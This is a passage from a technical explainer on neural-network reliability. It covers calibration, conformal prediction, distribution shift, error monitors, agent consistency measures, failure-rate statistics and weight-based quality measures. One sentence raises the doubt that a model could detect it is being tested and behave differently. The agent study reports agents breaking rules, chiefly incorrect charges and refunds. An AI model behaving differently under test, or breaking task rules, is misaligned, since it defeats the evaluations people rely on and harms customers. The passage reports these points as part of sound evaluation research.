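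Temperature scaling is not designed to improve discrimination. With two labels, it can't change the order of the confidence scores, and with more labels it can reorder them in ways that improve or worsen discrimination. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, argue that common calibration methods often make discrimination worse, but their results are mixed. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, cut the ECE from 21.7% to 9.2% while lowering the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.921. However, only two of the seven calibration methods in their main comparison lowered the AUROC on that dataset. In tests of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that calibration had improved more than discrimination.

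### Declining to answer

A system can abstain, or decline to answer, whenever its confidence is below a threshold. The share of inputs it still answers is its coverage, and the share of those answers that are wrong is its risk. A tester draws a risk-coverage curve by sorting the answers from most to least confident and calculating the risk as the threshold falls.

Network A's curve is flat because about 10% of its answers are wrong, whatever share of inputs it answers. Network B's risk is zero up to 90% coverage. Beyond that, it has to include wrong answers, so its risk rises to 5.3% at 95% coverage and 10% at full coverage.

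A network with lower test accuracy can have the better curve. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Ovadia and colleagues tested stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It had the lowest accuracy of any method on the ordinary test set, but on strongly shifted digits its high-confidence answers were more accurate than those of the other methods. A user who acts only on confident answers might therefore prefer it. The researchers found it hard to get the method working on larger datasets.

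### Inputs unlike the training data

A digit classifier has to divide its probability among ten digits even when the input is a letter. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such inputs. The simplest detector flags an input when the network's confidence falls below a threshold. Another uses the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, which is zero if one label has all the probability and highest if all labels are equally likely. AUROC can measure how well either detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

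Both detectors fail if the network is confident about unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues gave networks trained to recognize digits pictures from a different dataset, none of which showed a digit, and most methods still produced many confident answers.

Ensembles did better on other tasks. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained separately from different starting weights. If the networks disagree about an input, the average is spread over several labels and confidence falls. Underspecification helps here because equally accurate networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, as the ResNet-50 copies did on ObjectNet.

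Developers can also train a network to have low confidence on a collection of outliers, but this can reduce performance on familiar inputs. Huang (2026) tries to limit that loss in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* by adding a step that declines inputs on which calibration is likely to be poor. The results of outlier training also depend on which outliers developers choose, much as the results of a robustness test depend on which corruptions it includes.

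### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. It works with any trained classifier:

1. Set aside *n* labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each, calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives the correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
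3. Choose a tolerated error rate α.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold *q*.
5. For a new input, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most *q*.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85. The set then contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives a picture 60% for cat, 25% for fox, 10% for dog and 5% for wolf, the set is cat and fox.

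The guarantee is

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The 90% coverage guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, apart from ties, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate. But if the camera changes and the network does worse, new scores tend to be higher than the old ones, and coverage can fall below 90%.

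"Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the correct label, not the share of inputs the system answers. It is an average over all patients, so a doctor can't conclude that the set for a particular patient has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis. If nine tenths of patients are easy cases with 98% coverage and the rest are hard cases with 18%, the overall figure is still 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with only one label. Developers can run the procedure separately for each group of patients if they have enough labelled examples, but guarantees for individual inputs have strict limits, according to work by Foygel Barber and colleagues that Mattei and Loureiro cite.

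The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so the true coverage for any one set can differ from 90%. The difference is typically about 3 points with 99 calibration examples and about 1 point with 999. Huang develops a procedure that meets a risk limit with a probability the developer chooses, such as 80%, rather than only on average over calibration sets.

A system that always returns every label has perfect coverage but no practical value, so the size of the sets matters too. Huang notes that a poor network tends to produce uninformative sets. High accuracy does not guarantee useful confidence estimates. In *Beyond Accuracy: Reliability and Uncertainty Estimation in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) compared two networks on pictures of clothing and found that the more accurate one was also more overconfident. They tested only two networks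 on one dataset, so this result does not establish a general rule.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Good calibration on familiar inputs often doesn't carry over to shifted ones, as with the retina networks whose confidence curves nearly matched until the camera changed. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published the first large comparison of methods under such shifts, using corrupted images, unfamiliar text and altered advertising data. Accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores both worsened with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images and mild corruptions, but its calibration error rose sharply under stronger ones. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no scaling.

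Ensembles did best on most tasks, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no such improvement under medium or strong shifts, so the ensembles' greater size alone doesn't explain their advantage.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that correcting the confidence of recent image models after training improved their calibration on familiar and mildly corrupted pictures, but could worsen it under severe shifts. This can happen when a network is underconfident on familiar pictures, because the correction then raises its confidence on all pictures, including those it gets wrong. After correction, the recent models still had a lower calibration error than older ones.

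Temperature scaling can't correct for a shift that is absent from the calibration data. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a temperature fitted on clean satellite images left the calibration error under heavy cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 without scaling. Replacing the final layer with one based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

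Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar trade-off on real shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts such as a new medical scanner, a different tissue stain or another location. Networks that started from foundation models, already trained on large general datasets, were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles also improved calibration.

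For single networks, the most effective correction was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary pictures. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well as a method designed for shifts. But the added pictures often worsened calibration on familiar inputs, so a developer who expects few shifts may reasonably leave them out. In ensembles, they often worsened calibration under shift too, and Roschewitz and colleagues recommend calibrating each network with ordinary data before averaging.

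If developers have unlabelled inputs from the new setting, they can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble those inputs. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this works only if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and the old data covers the kinds of input that occur in the new setting. The changing symptoms of Covid-19 would break the first condition.

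### Confidence in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities can be well calibrated even if the model's confidence in its whole answers is not. A tester can measure confidence in an answer by asking the same question many times. If eight of ten sampled answers name the same city, the model's confidence in that city is 0.8. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with that confidence will be correct.

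Mattei and Loureiro, citing 2025 work by Nakkiran and colleagues, report that language models are fairly well calibrated in both senses after their initial training on text. Later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, can damage calibration, and so can step-by-step reasoning. Developers can refit the temperature on labelled questions. Most users instead set it by hand to control how varied the text is, so there is no reason to expect good calibration.

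A tester has to check separately whether statements such as "I am 90% sure" are calibrated, because the model generates them as text, and the number stated need not match either the token probabilities or the share of repeated answers that agree. The test compares the stated confidence with the actual share of right answers over many such statements, using the same formulas as for any other confidence score.

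### Monitors that use a network's internal activations

Some tools try to predict errors from a network's internal activations or weights instead of its stated confidence. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce the results of two of them and adapted a third for the same purpose:

- SelfChecker compares the activations in each layer with those of the training examples for each label. It raises an alarm if most of the selected layers point to a different label from the network's answer.
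- DeepInfer works backwards from a required output to conditions on the input, and checks how far each new input violates them.
- Prophecy uses decision trees to learn which activations accompany right and wrong answers.

The researchers could reproduce only some of the published results. DeepInfer's results matched on 8 of the 29 small networks in its package, all of which process tables of data. The researchers traced some of the differences to duplicated scripts and hard-coded values. SelfChecker's results matched on the only network supplied with it, an image classifier for CIFAR-10. But SelfChecker crashed on tables and DeepInfer crashed on images until the researchers modified them. Prophecy ran on both without changes. Three tools are too few to judge the field, but the study shows that published code may not work on a developer's own network.

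The SelfChecker monitor caught 1,251 of the network's 1,955 errors and raised false alarms on 239 of its 8,045 right answers. If a person checked every alarm and corrected every error among them, the network would still classify 85% of the pictures on its own. Its error rate on those would be 8.3%, compared with 19.6% on all the pictures.

The study's comparison of the three tools is less convincing because some of its published counts are inconsistent. The study ranks DeepInfer best on average. The errors a monitor catches and those it misses should add up to the errors the network made, but DeepInfer's counts for the image classifier add up to 4,401 instead of 1,955. SelfChecker's counts for one of the table networks add up to 538 instead of 202. The ranking therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it. Pinconschi and colleagues also note that monitors of this kind are mainly suited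 to inputs that resemble the training data, so a developer who expects the inputs to shift has to test the monitor on shifted inputs too.

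## Consistency between runs and the rate of failure in use

Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs on the same task give the same outcome. A tester can measure a language model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times, but a user normally asks once and gets whichever answer comes up. If the answers vary, one success in testing is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

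### Why identical inputs can give different answers

The most obvious cause of differences between runs is sampling. The program that runs a language model picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can change too. An ordinary image classifier has no such step, because its program takes the label with the highest score.

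Users can often switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token. Even then, the output isn't fully repeatable. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so less than a tenth of the time. These figures count differences in the text, many of which may not have changed the substance of the answer.

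The remaining variation comes from floating-point rounding, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this order varies mainly because servers process users' requests together in batches of different sizes. A common explanation is that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish unpredictably, but multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on one processor gave results identical to the last bit. The results changed when the number of rows in the multiplication changed. The software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is, which users can't control.

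In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how benchmark scores varied when they ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or about three problems, on the 30-problem mathematics competition AIME 2024. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it was 1.04 points.

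In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead. Reasoning models write long answers and often give the top two tokens nearly equal probabilities, so there are many points where a small error can change which token they choose.

With 32-bit calculations, the standard deviation on AIME fell to zero. Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Both remedies can slow the model down. Customers of a commercial service usually can't apply either, so they have to measure the variation by repeating their tests.

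### Two agents with 80% success

Variation between runs matters more for an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a database to carry out a task in many steps. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks many times. Agent A always solves the same eight and always fails the other two. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time, and its runs are independent.

| Average over the ten tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
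|---|---|---|
| Success in one run | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Success in all of five runs | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Success in at least one of five runs | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent B's chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For agent B it is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 on every task.

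Agent A is easier to manage, because its owners can find the two tasks it fails and give them to someone else. But agent B is better if its owners can easily check results and undo mistakes, since it will almost certainly succeed within five attempts. Even without a check, taking the majority answer of five runs would raise its success rate to 94%, provided there is only one right answer. Repeated runs don't help agent A with the two tasks it can't solve. If agent B issues refunds, however, its first decision takes effect, and two customers with the same claim may get different decisions.

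### Twelve measures of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton study, uses this formula as one of twelve measures. The researchers derived four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
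|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run into another |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
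| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
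| Predictability | Both together | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

The two measures of actions can differ a great deal. If an agent searches, reads and edits in one run but reads, searches and edits in another, it scores 1 for types of action but only one third for order, because turning one list into the other takes two edits and each list has three steps.

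The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier measure for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a high average.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

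Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of tools and data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used another language model to check whether it had broken any rules.

Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The dimensions also improved unevenly:

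- Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, and the size of the effect varied considerably between models.
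- Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse.
- Recent models broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability and safety for almost every agent, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing these tasks did not reliably improve consistency or robustness.

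Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and that they tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold might give a different result. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes, and other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. The team set the temperature to zero where they could, so their results may overestimate the consistency of agents that need a higher temperature for the best accuracy.

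The reasoning models had no temperature setting and ran on their providers' defaults. Some of their variation between runs may therefore come from sampling, which the researchers had switched off in other models. This could hide some progress in consistency.

With only five runs per task, the measured outcome consistency is also too high on average. With *K* runs, the expected score exceeds the true one by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. Agent B, whose true score is 0.36, would average about 0.49 over many such tests. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

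### Whether greater capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that sufficiently capable agents would make these measures redundant. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is also calibrated if it always reports full confidence. They accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers keep moving to harder ones.

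For a given average success rate, an agent is most consistent if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others, like agent A, and least consistent if it has the same success rate on every task, like agent B. The table gives the resulting ranges, which show how close to perfect an agent has to be.

| Average success | Outcome consistency | Five successes in a row | 100 successes in a row |
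|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36–1 | 0.33–0.80 | 0.00–0.80 |
| 95% | 0.81–1 | 0.77–0.95 | 0.01–0.95 |
| 99% | 0.96–1 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.37–0.99 |

If an agent is 99% accurate, a user who repeats a task five times hardly needs a separate measure of consistency. A company that runs the same task 100 times a day still needs one, because its chance of a day without failures could be anywhere from 37% to 99%. High accuracy is even less of a substitute for measuring robustness, since an agent can be highly accurate on the original instructions and much less accurate when someone rewords them.

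The objection does reveal a weakness in the overall score. The researchers describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but the Brier measure isn't. If an agent always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, it scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. Better accuracy therefore raises the overall score even if the agent is no better at recognising its failures, which makes the small gains over 24 months look even less impressive.

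Consistency is also undesirable in some applications. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time scores perfectly on consistency but is of little use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users weight the measures by purpose and set higher standards for agents that act without human review.

### What a run without failures proves

The measures so far describe performance on a benchmark, but an operator also needs to know how often the system will fail in use. Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

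(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find an upper limit for *p*, look for the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 30,000 it is about 0.01%. If the true rate were higher than the limit, a run without failures would happen less than one time in 20. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

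The rule holds only if the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Five successful runs on each of the 26 τ-bench tasks would give 130 successes but cover only 26 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of the agent's future work, the upper limit on the share of tasks it can't solve would be about 11%, not the 2.3% that the rule gives for 130 trials. The system must also behave the same way in use as it did in testing, which is doubtful if a model can detect that it is being tested.

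A network with a low failure rate per decision can still fail often. A network that checks ten camera images per second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it fails on one image in a million, it will fail about once every 28 hours.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation often requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this figure is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

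By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate requires three billion hours without failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar calculation for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. The average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

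Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten testing enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six faults from a program. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take longer to find because testing reveals the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

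They also calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a test. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To claim an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer needs a billion hours of failure-free testing or strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a simple design, a proof or a record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even a combination of these fell far short of supporting such a claim for complex software.

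Comparing the outputs of several systems catches fewer failures when the systems tend to fail on the same inputs. If two networks each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in a million. But some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each network fails on 10% of a hard group that makes up 1% of inputs, and never on the rest. Even if their failures are independent within that group, they fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together.

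Testing can run faster than real use, but this helps most with systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input per day needs 1.32 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubts are then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the test program can tell right outputs from wrong ones. For an image classifier, checking three billion outputs by hand at one second each would take 95 years without a break.

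The lowest failure rate that testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the claim, often attributed to them, that testing can't support rates below one in 10,000 or 100,000. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, which is feasible for many networks.

### The operational profile

A failure rate applies to a particular mix of inputs. An operational profile lists the kinds of input a system receives and the share of use that each accounts for. If kind *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of use and has an error rate *e*ᵢ, then

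overall error = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

Suppose a pedestrian-detection network has an error rate of 1% by day and 20% at night. A customer who uses it at night 5% of the time will see an overall error rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. A customer who uses the same network at night 40% of the time will see 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%. Even for the first customer, about half of the errors happen at night.

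A developer who knows the error rate for each kind of input can recalculate the overall error rate for a new customer, but the test set needs enough examples of rare kinds. In a test set of 1,000 images with 50 taken at night, the night error rate has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the estimated overall rate for the second customer has a standard error of about 2.3 points. With 500 images of each kind, the latter falls to 0.8 points. The rule of three also applies to each kind separately. If 3,000 trials without failure include only 150 at night, the rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1% for the overall error rate but about 2% for the night rate.

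This calculation assumes that the error rate within each kind stays the same. The result would be wrong if the new customer's streets were darker, or if fog were common there and the test set had none.

### Testing on inputs from actual use

Operational testing avoids the need to list every kind of input. The tester draws a random sample from actual use, finds the correct output for each input and counts the failures. With *F* failures in *T* trials, the estimated reliability is

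*R* = 1 − *F*/*T*

This uses the test accuracy formula, but with inputs from where the network is used. These inputs come without correct labels, so there is no ready way to tell whether an output is right, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Experts can label the sample by hand, but this is slow, so some researchers try to choose a small set of inputs that represents the rest.

Others use automatic substitutes for the labels. Guerriero, in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (2020), compared two of these on a network that reads handwritten digits. He hid the labels of 39,500 digits, ran 20,000 tests, and later used the hidden labels to calculate the true reliability, about 96%. The first substitute, a set of rules for identifying implausible outputs, some of them learned from the training data, gave about 92% because it flagged some right answers as failures.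 The second took the majority answer of three networks as correct and gave about 98.5% because the networks sometimes made the same mistake.

These differences are large relative to the true failure rate of 4%. The rules gave an estimate nearly double that rate, and the majority vote gave one less than half of it. Guerriero prefers the rules, since underestimating reliability is usually safer than overestimating it. However, two of the rules required the tester to know whether each input's digit was in the low or high half, which a tester with unlabelled inputs would not normally know.

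Label errors also limit how low a failure rate a tester can measure. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 trials. The tester can recheck those 30 cases by hand, but will still miss any case where the network and the label are wrong in the same way.

Failures in use also tend to cluster, for instance when a foggy morning affects every image for three hours, so thousands of images from one clear week are much weaker evidence than the same number spread over a year. Changing the prompt or a tool can invalidate earlier evidence, just as retraining can, so Pan and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts.

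## What architecture, weights and activations reveal

Besides measuring how often a network fails, a developer can look for evidence of reliability in its architecture, weights and activations. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which the developer fixes before training. Some architectures guarantee a property for every possible input, but measures of weights and activations only correlate with good behaviour, often weakly.

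### Properties fixed by design

Swapping the two questions in a pair changed BERT's answer on 4.4% of pairs. A developer can cut this to zero without any training. If *s*(a, b) is the network's score for the questions in one order, the system can use

*s*(a, b) + *s*(b, a)

This sum is the same in either order. The same idea works for larger collections, such as the items in a shopping basket or the points measured by a laser scanner. One network, *h*, processes each item separately, the system adds up the results, and a second network, *g*, turns the total into an answer:

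*f*(x₁, …, xₙ) = *g*(*h*(x₁) + … + *h*(xₙ))

Addition gives the same result in any order, so the order of the inputs doesn't affect the answer, apart from tiny rounding differences. This would be a fault in a system that processes sentences, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things.

Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the output. A lender might require, for example, that an extra missed payment never reduces the predicted risk. This holds for every applicant if no weight on any path from the missed-payments input to the output is negative and the non-linear function never decreases, as with ReLU. Anyone with access to the weights can check the condition on the weights directly.

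With ReLU and no negative weights on those paths, the predicted risk can rise at a steady or increasing rate but never level off, so the network can't learn that the tenth missed payment matters less than the second. Activation functions that flatten out, such as the sigmoid, avoid this problem.

Each guarantee rules out only one kind of error. A network that gives every applicant the same score is perfectly monotonic.

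### A limit on how fast the output can change

A network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input. For any two inputs x and x′, its vectors of label scores satisfy

‖*f*(x′) − *f*(x)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖

where both distances are straight-line (ℓ2) distances. The developer can ensure this layer by layer. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so it is enough to keep each layer's weights from stretching any vector.

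This limit provides a certificate of robustness. Suppose the top score is 0.5 higher than the next. To change the answer, an attacker has to close that gap. The shortest way is to lower the top score by 0.25 and raise the runner-up by 0.25, which moves the output by

√(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35

The output can't change by more than the input does, so changing the picture by less than 0.35 can't alter the label. In general, if the margin is *m*, no change smaller than *m*/√2 can alter the label.

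This certificate takes only one run of the network, while randomized smoothing takes many and carries a chance of sampling error. It also doesn't need the search that a formal verifier does. But its radius of 0.35 is small. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture equally, the guarantee covers a change of about 1.6 out of 255 steps in each.

For an ordinary network, a developer can multiply the layers' largest stretching factors to get an upper limit for the whole network. If three layers can each stretch a vector by a factor of 2, the limit is 8, and the radius for the same margin falls to 0.04. The true limit may be much lower than 8, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. Building the limit into the network's design or training keeps this estimate useful.

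A tight Lipschitz limit greatly reduces accuracy on difficult tasks. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a network with such a limit that labelled roughly 46% of ImageNet pictures correctly. About 35% were both labelled correctly and certified to a radius of 0.14. The ordinary ResNet-50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy.

This loss comes from training for large margins relative to the Lipschitz limit, not from the limit alone. Dividing all of a network's scores by 8 divides its limit by 8 without changing any label, but it also divides the margins by 8, so the safe radius stays the same. A developer who doesn't expect deliberate attacks may reasonably decide that the certificate isn't worth the loss.

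### Sharp and flat minima

Training ends near a minimum of the loss, and sharpness measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from that minimum. Researchers have long suspected that networks at flat minima perform better on new data. New data shift the loss surface slightly, which should raise the loss only a little if the minimum is flat.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a basic objection to judging generalization by the sharpness of a minimum. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by 100 and dividing the weights out of it by 100 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but can change the sharpness enormously.

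Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how sharp their minima look. For example, suppose a network's output is *w*₂ × ReLU(*w*₁x), and the correct output for x = 1 is 1. With both weights at 1, the squared error is zero, and raising *w*₂ by 0.01 gives an output of 1.01 and an error of 0.0001. Setting *w*₁ to 100 and *w*₂ to 0.01 leaves the output unchanged for every x, but raising *w*₂ by 0.01 now doubles the output at x = 1 to 2 and gives an error of 1. The second minimum therefore looks 10,000 times as sharp as the first.

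One fix is to measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Raising *w*₂ by 1% then gives an output of 1.01 in both versions. This measure, called adaptive sharpness, removes the objection but doesn't establish that flat minima are better.

Experiments have given mixed evidence on whether sharpness predicts generalization. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) trained over 10,000 image networks with different settings and compared more than 40 measures. Those based on sharpness were among the best at predicting the gap between training and test performance. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) examined adaptive sharpness in more modern networks, including transformers. It didn't correlate well with performance on new data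 and mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks did better on shifted data, so a developer who chose the flattest network would have chosen a less robust one.

### Judging a network from its weights alone

Measuring sharpness still requires data, because it involves calculating the loss. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) used only the weights in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data*. Their method would help someone who downloads a network and has no suitable test set.

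They treat each layer's weights as a matrix W with *N* rows and calculate the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/*N*. Each eigenvalue shows how strongly the layer amplifies one direction in its input. In a matrix of ordinary random numbers, they all fall within a limited range. Training tends to produce a few much larger ones, whose frequency falls off roughly as a power law:

frequency of λ ∝ λ^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues, and Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer has learned strong correlations from the data. Their main score for a network with *L* layers is

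(1/*L*) Σₗ αₗ log λ_max,ₗ

where λ_max,ₗ is the largest eigenvalue in layer *l*. A lower score should mean a better network.

The researchers compared measures based on power-law exponents, and simpler measures of the size of the weights, with the published test accuracies of hundreds of public image and language models. The simpler measures also followed accuracy among well-trained models, but often didn't distinguish them from poorly trained ones. For example, they ranked OpenAI's original GPT above the better-trained GPT-2, while the power-law exponents ranked the two correctly. The power-law measures were also better at ranking models within one family of architectures.

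Public model families are an imperfect test because their members usually differ in depth and size as well as quality, so a measure that merely follows depth could rank them well. Yang, Theisen and colleagues ran a more controlled check in *Test Accuracy vs. Generalization Gap* (2023). They varied the data, model size and training settings of hundreds of transformers, and also covered 51 public language models. Measures based on heavy tails again did better than more popular ones. Martin and Mahoney were among the researchers, so this isn't an independent replication.

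The studies evaluate these scores by how well they predict test accuracy, so even a score that predicted it perfectly would be of limited use here. It could be used to estimate test accuracy when there is no test set. But to help choose among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, it would have to predict how they differ on pixelated pictures, and predicting test accuracy well is no evidence that it can.

### Coverage of code and coverage of networks

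Structural coverage uses activations to judge a set of tests rather than the network. The idea comes from ordinary software, where engineers measure statement coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run, because a fault in a line that no test runs will go unnoticed.

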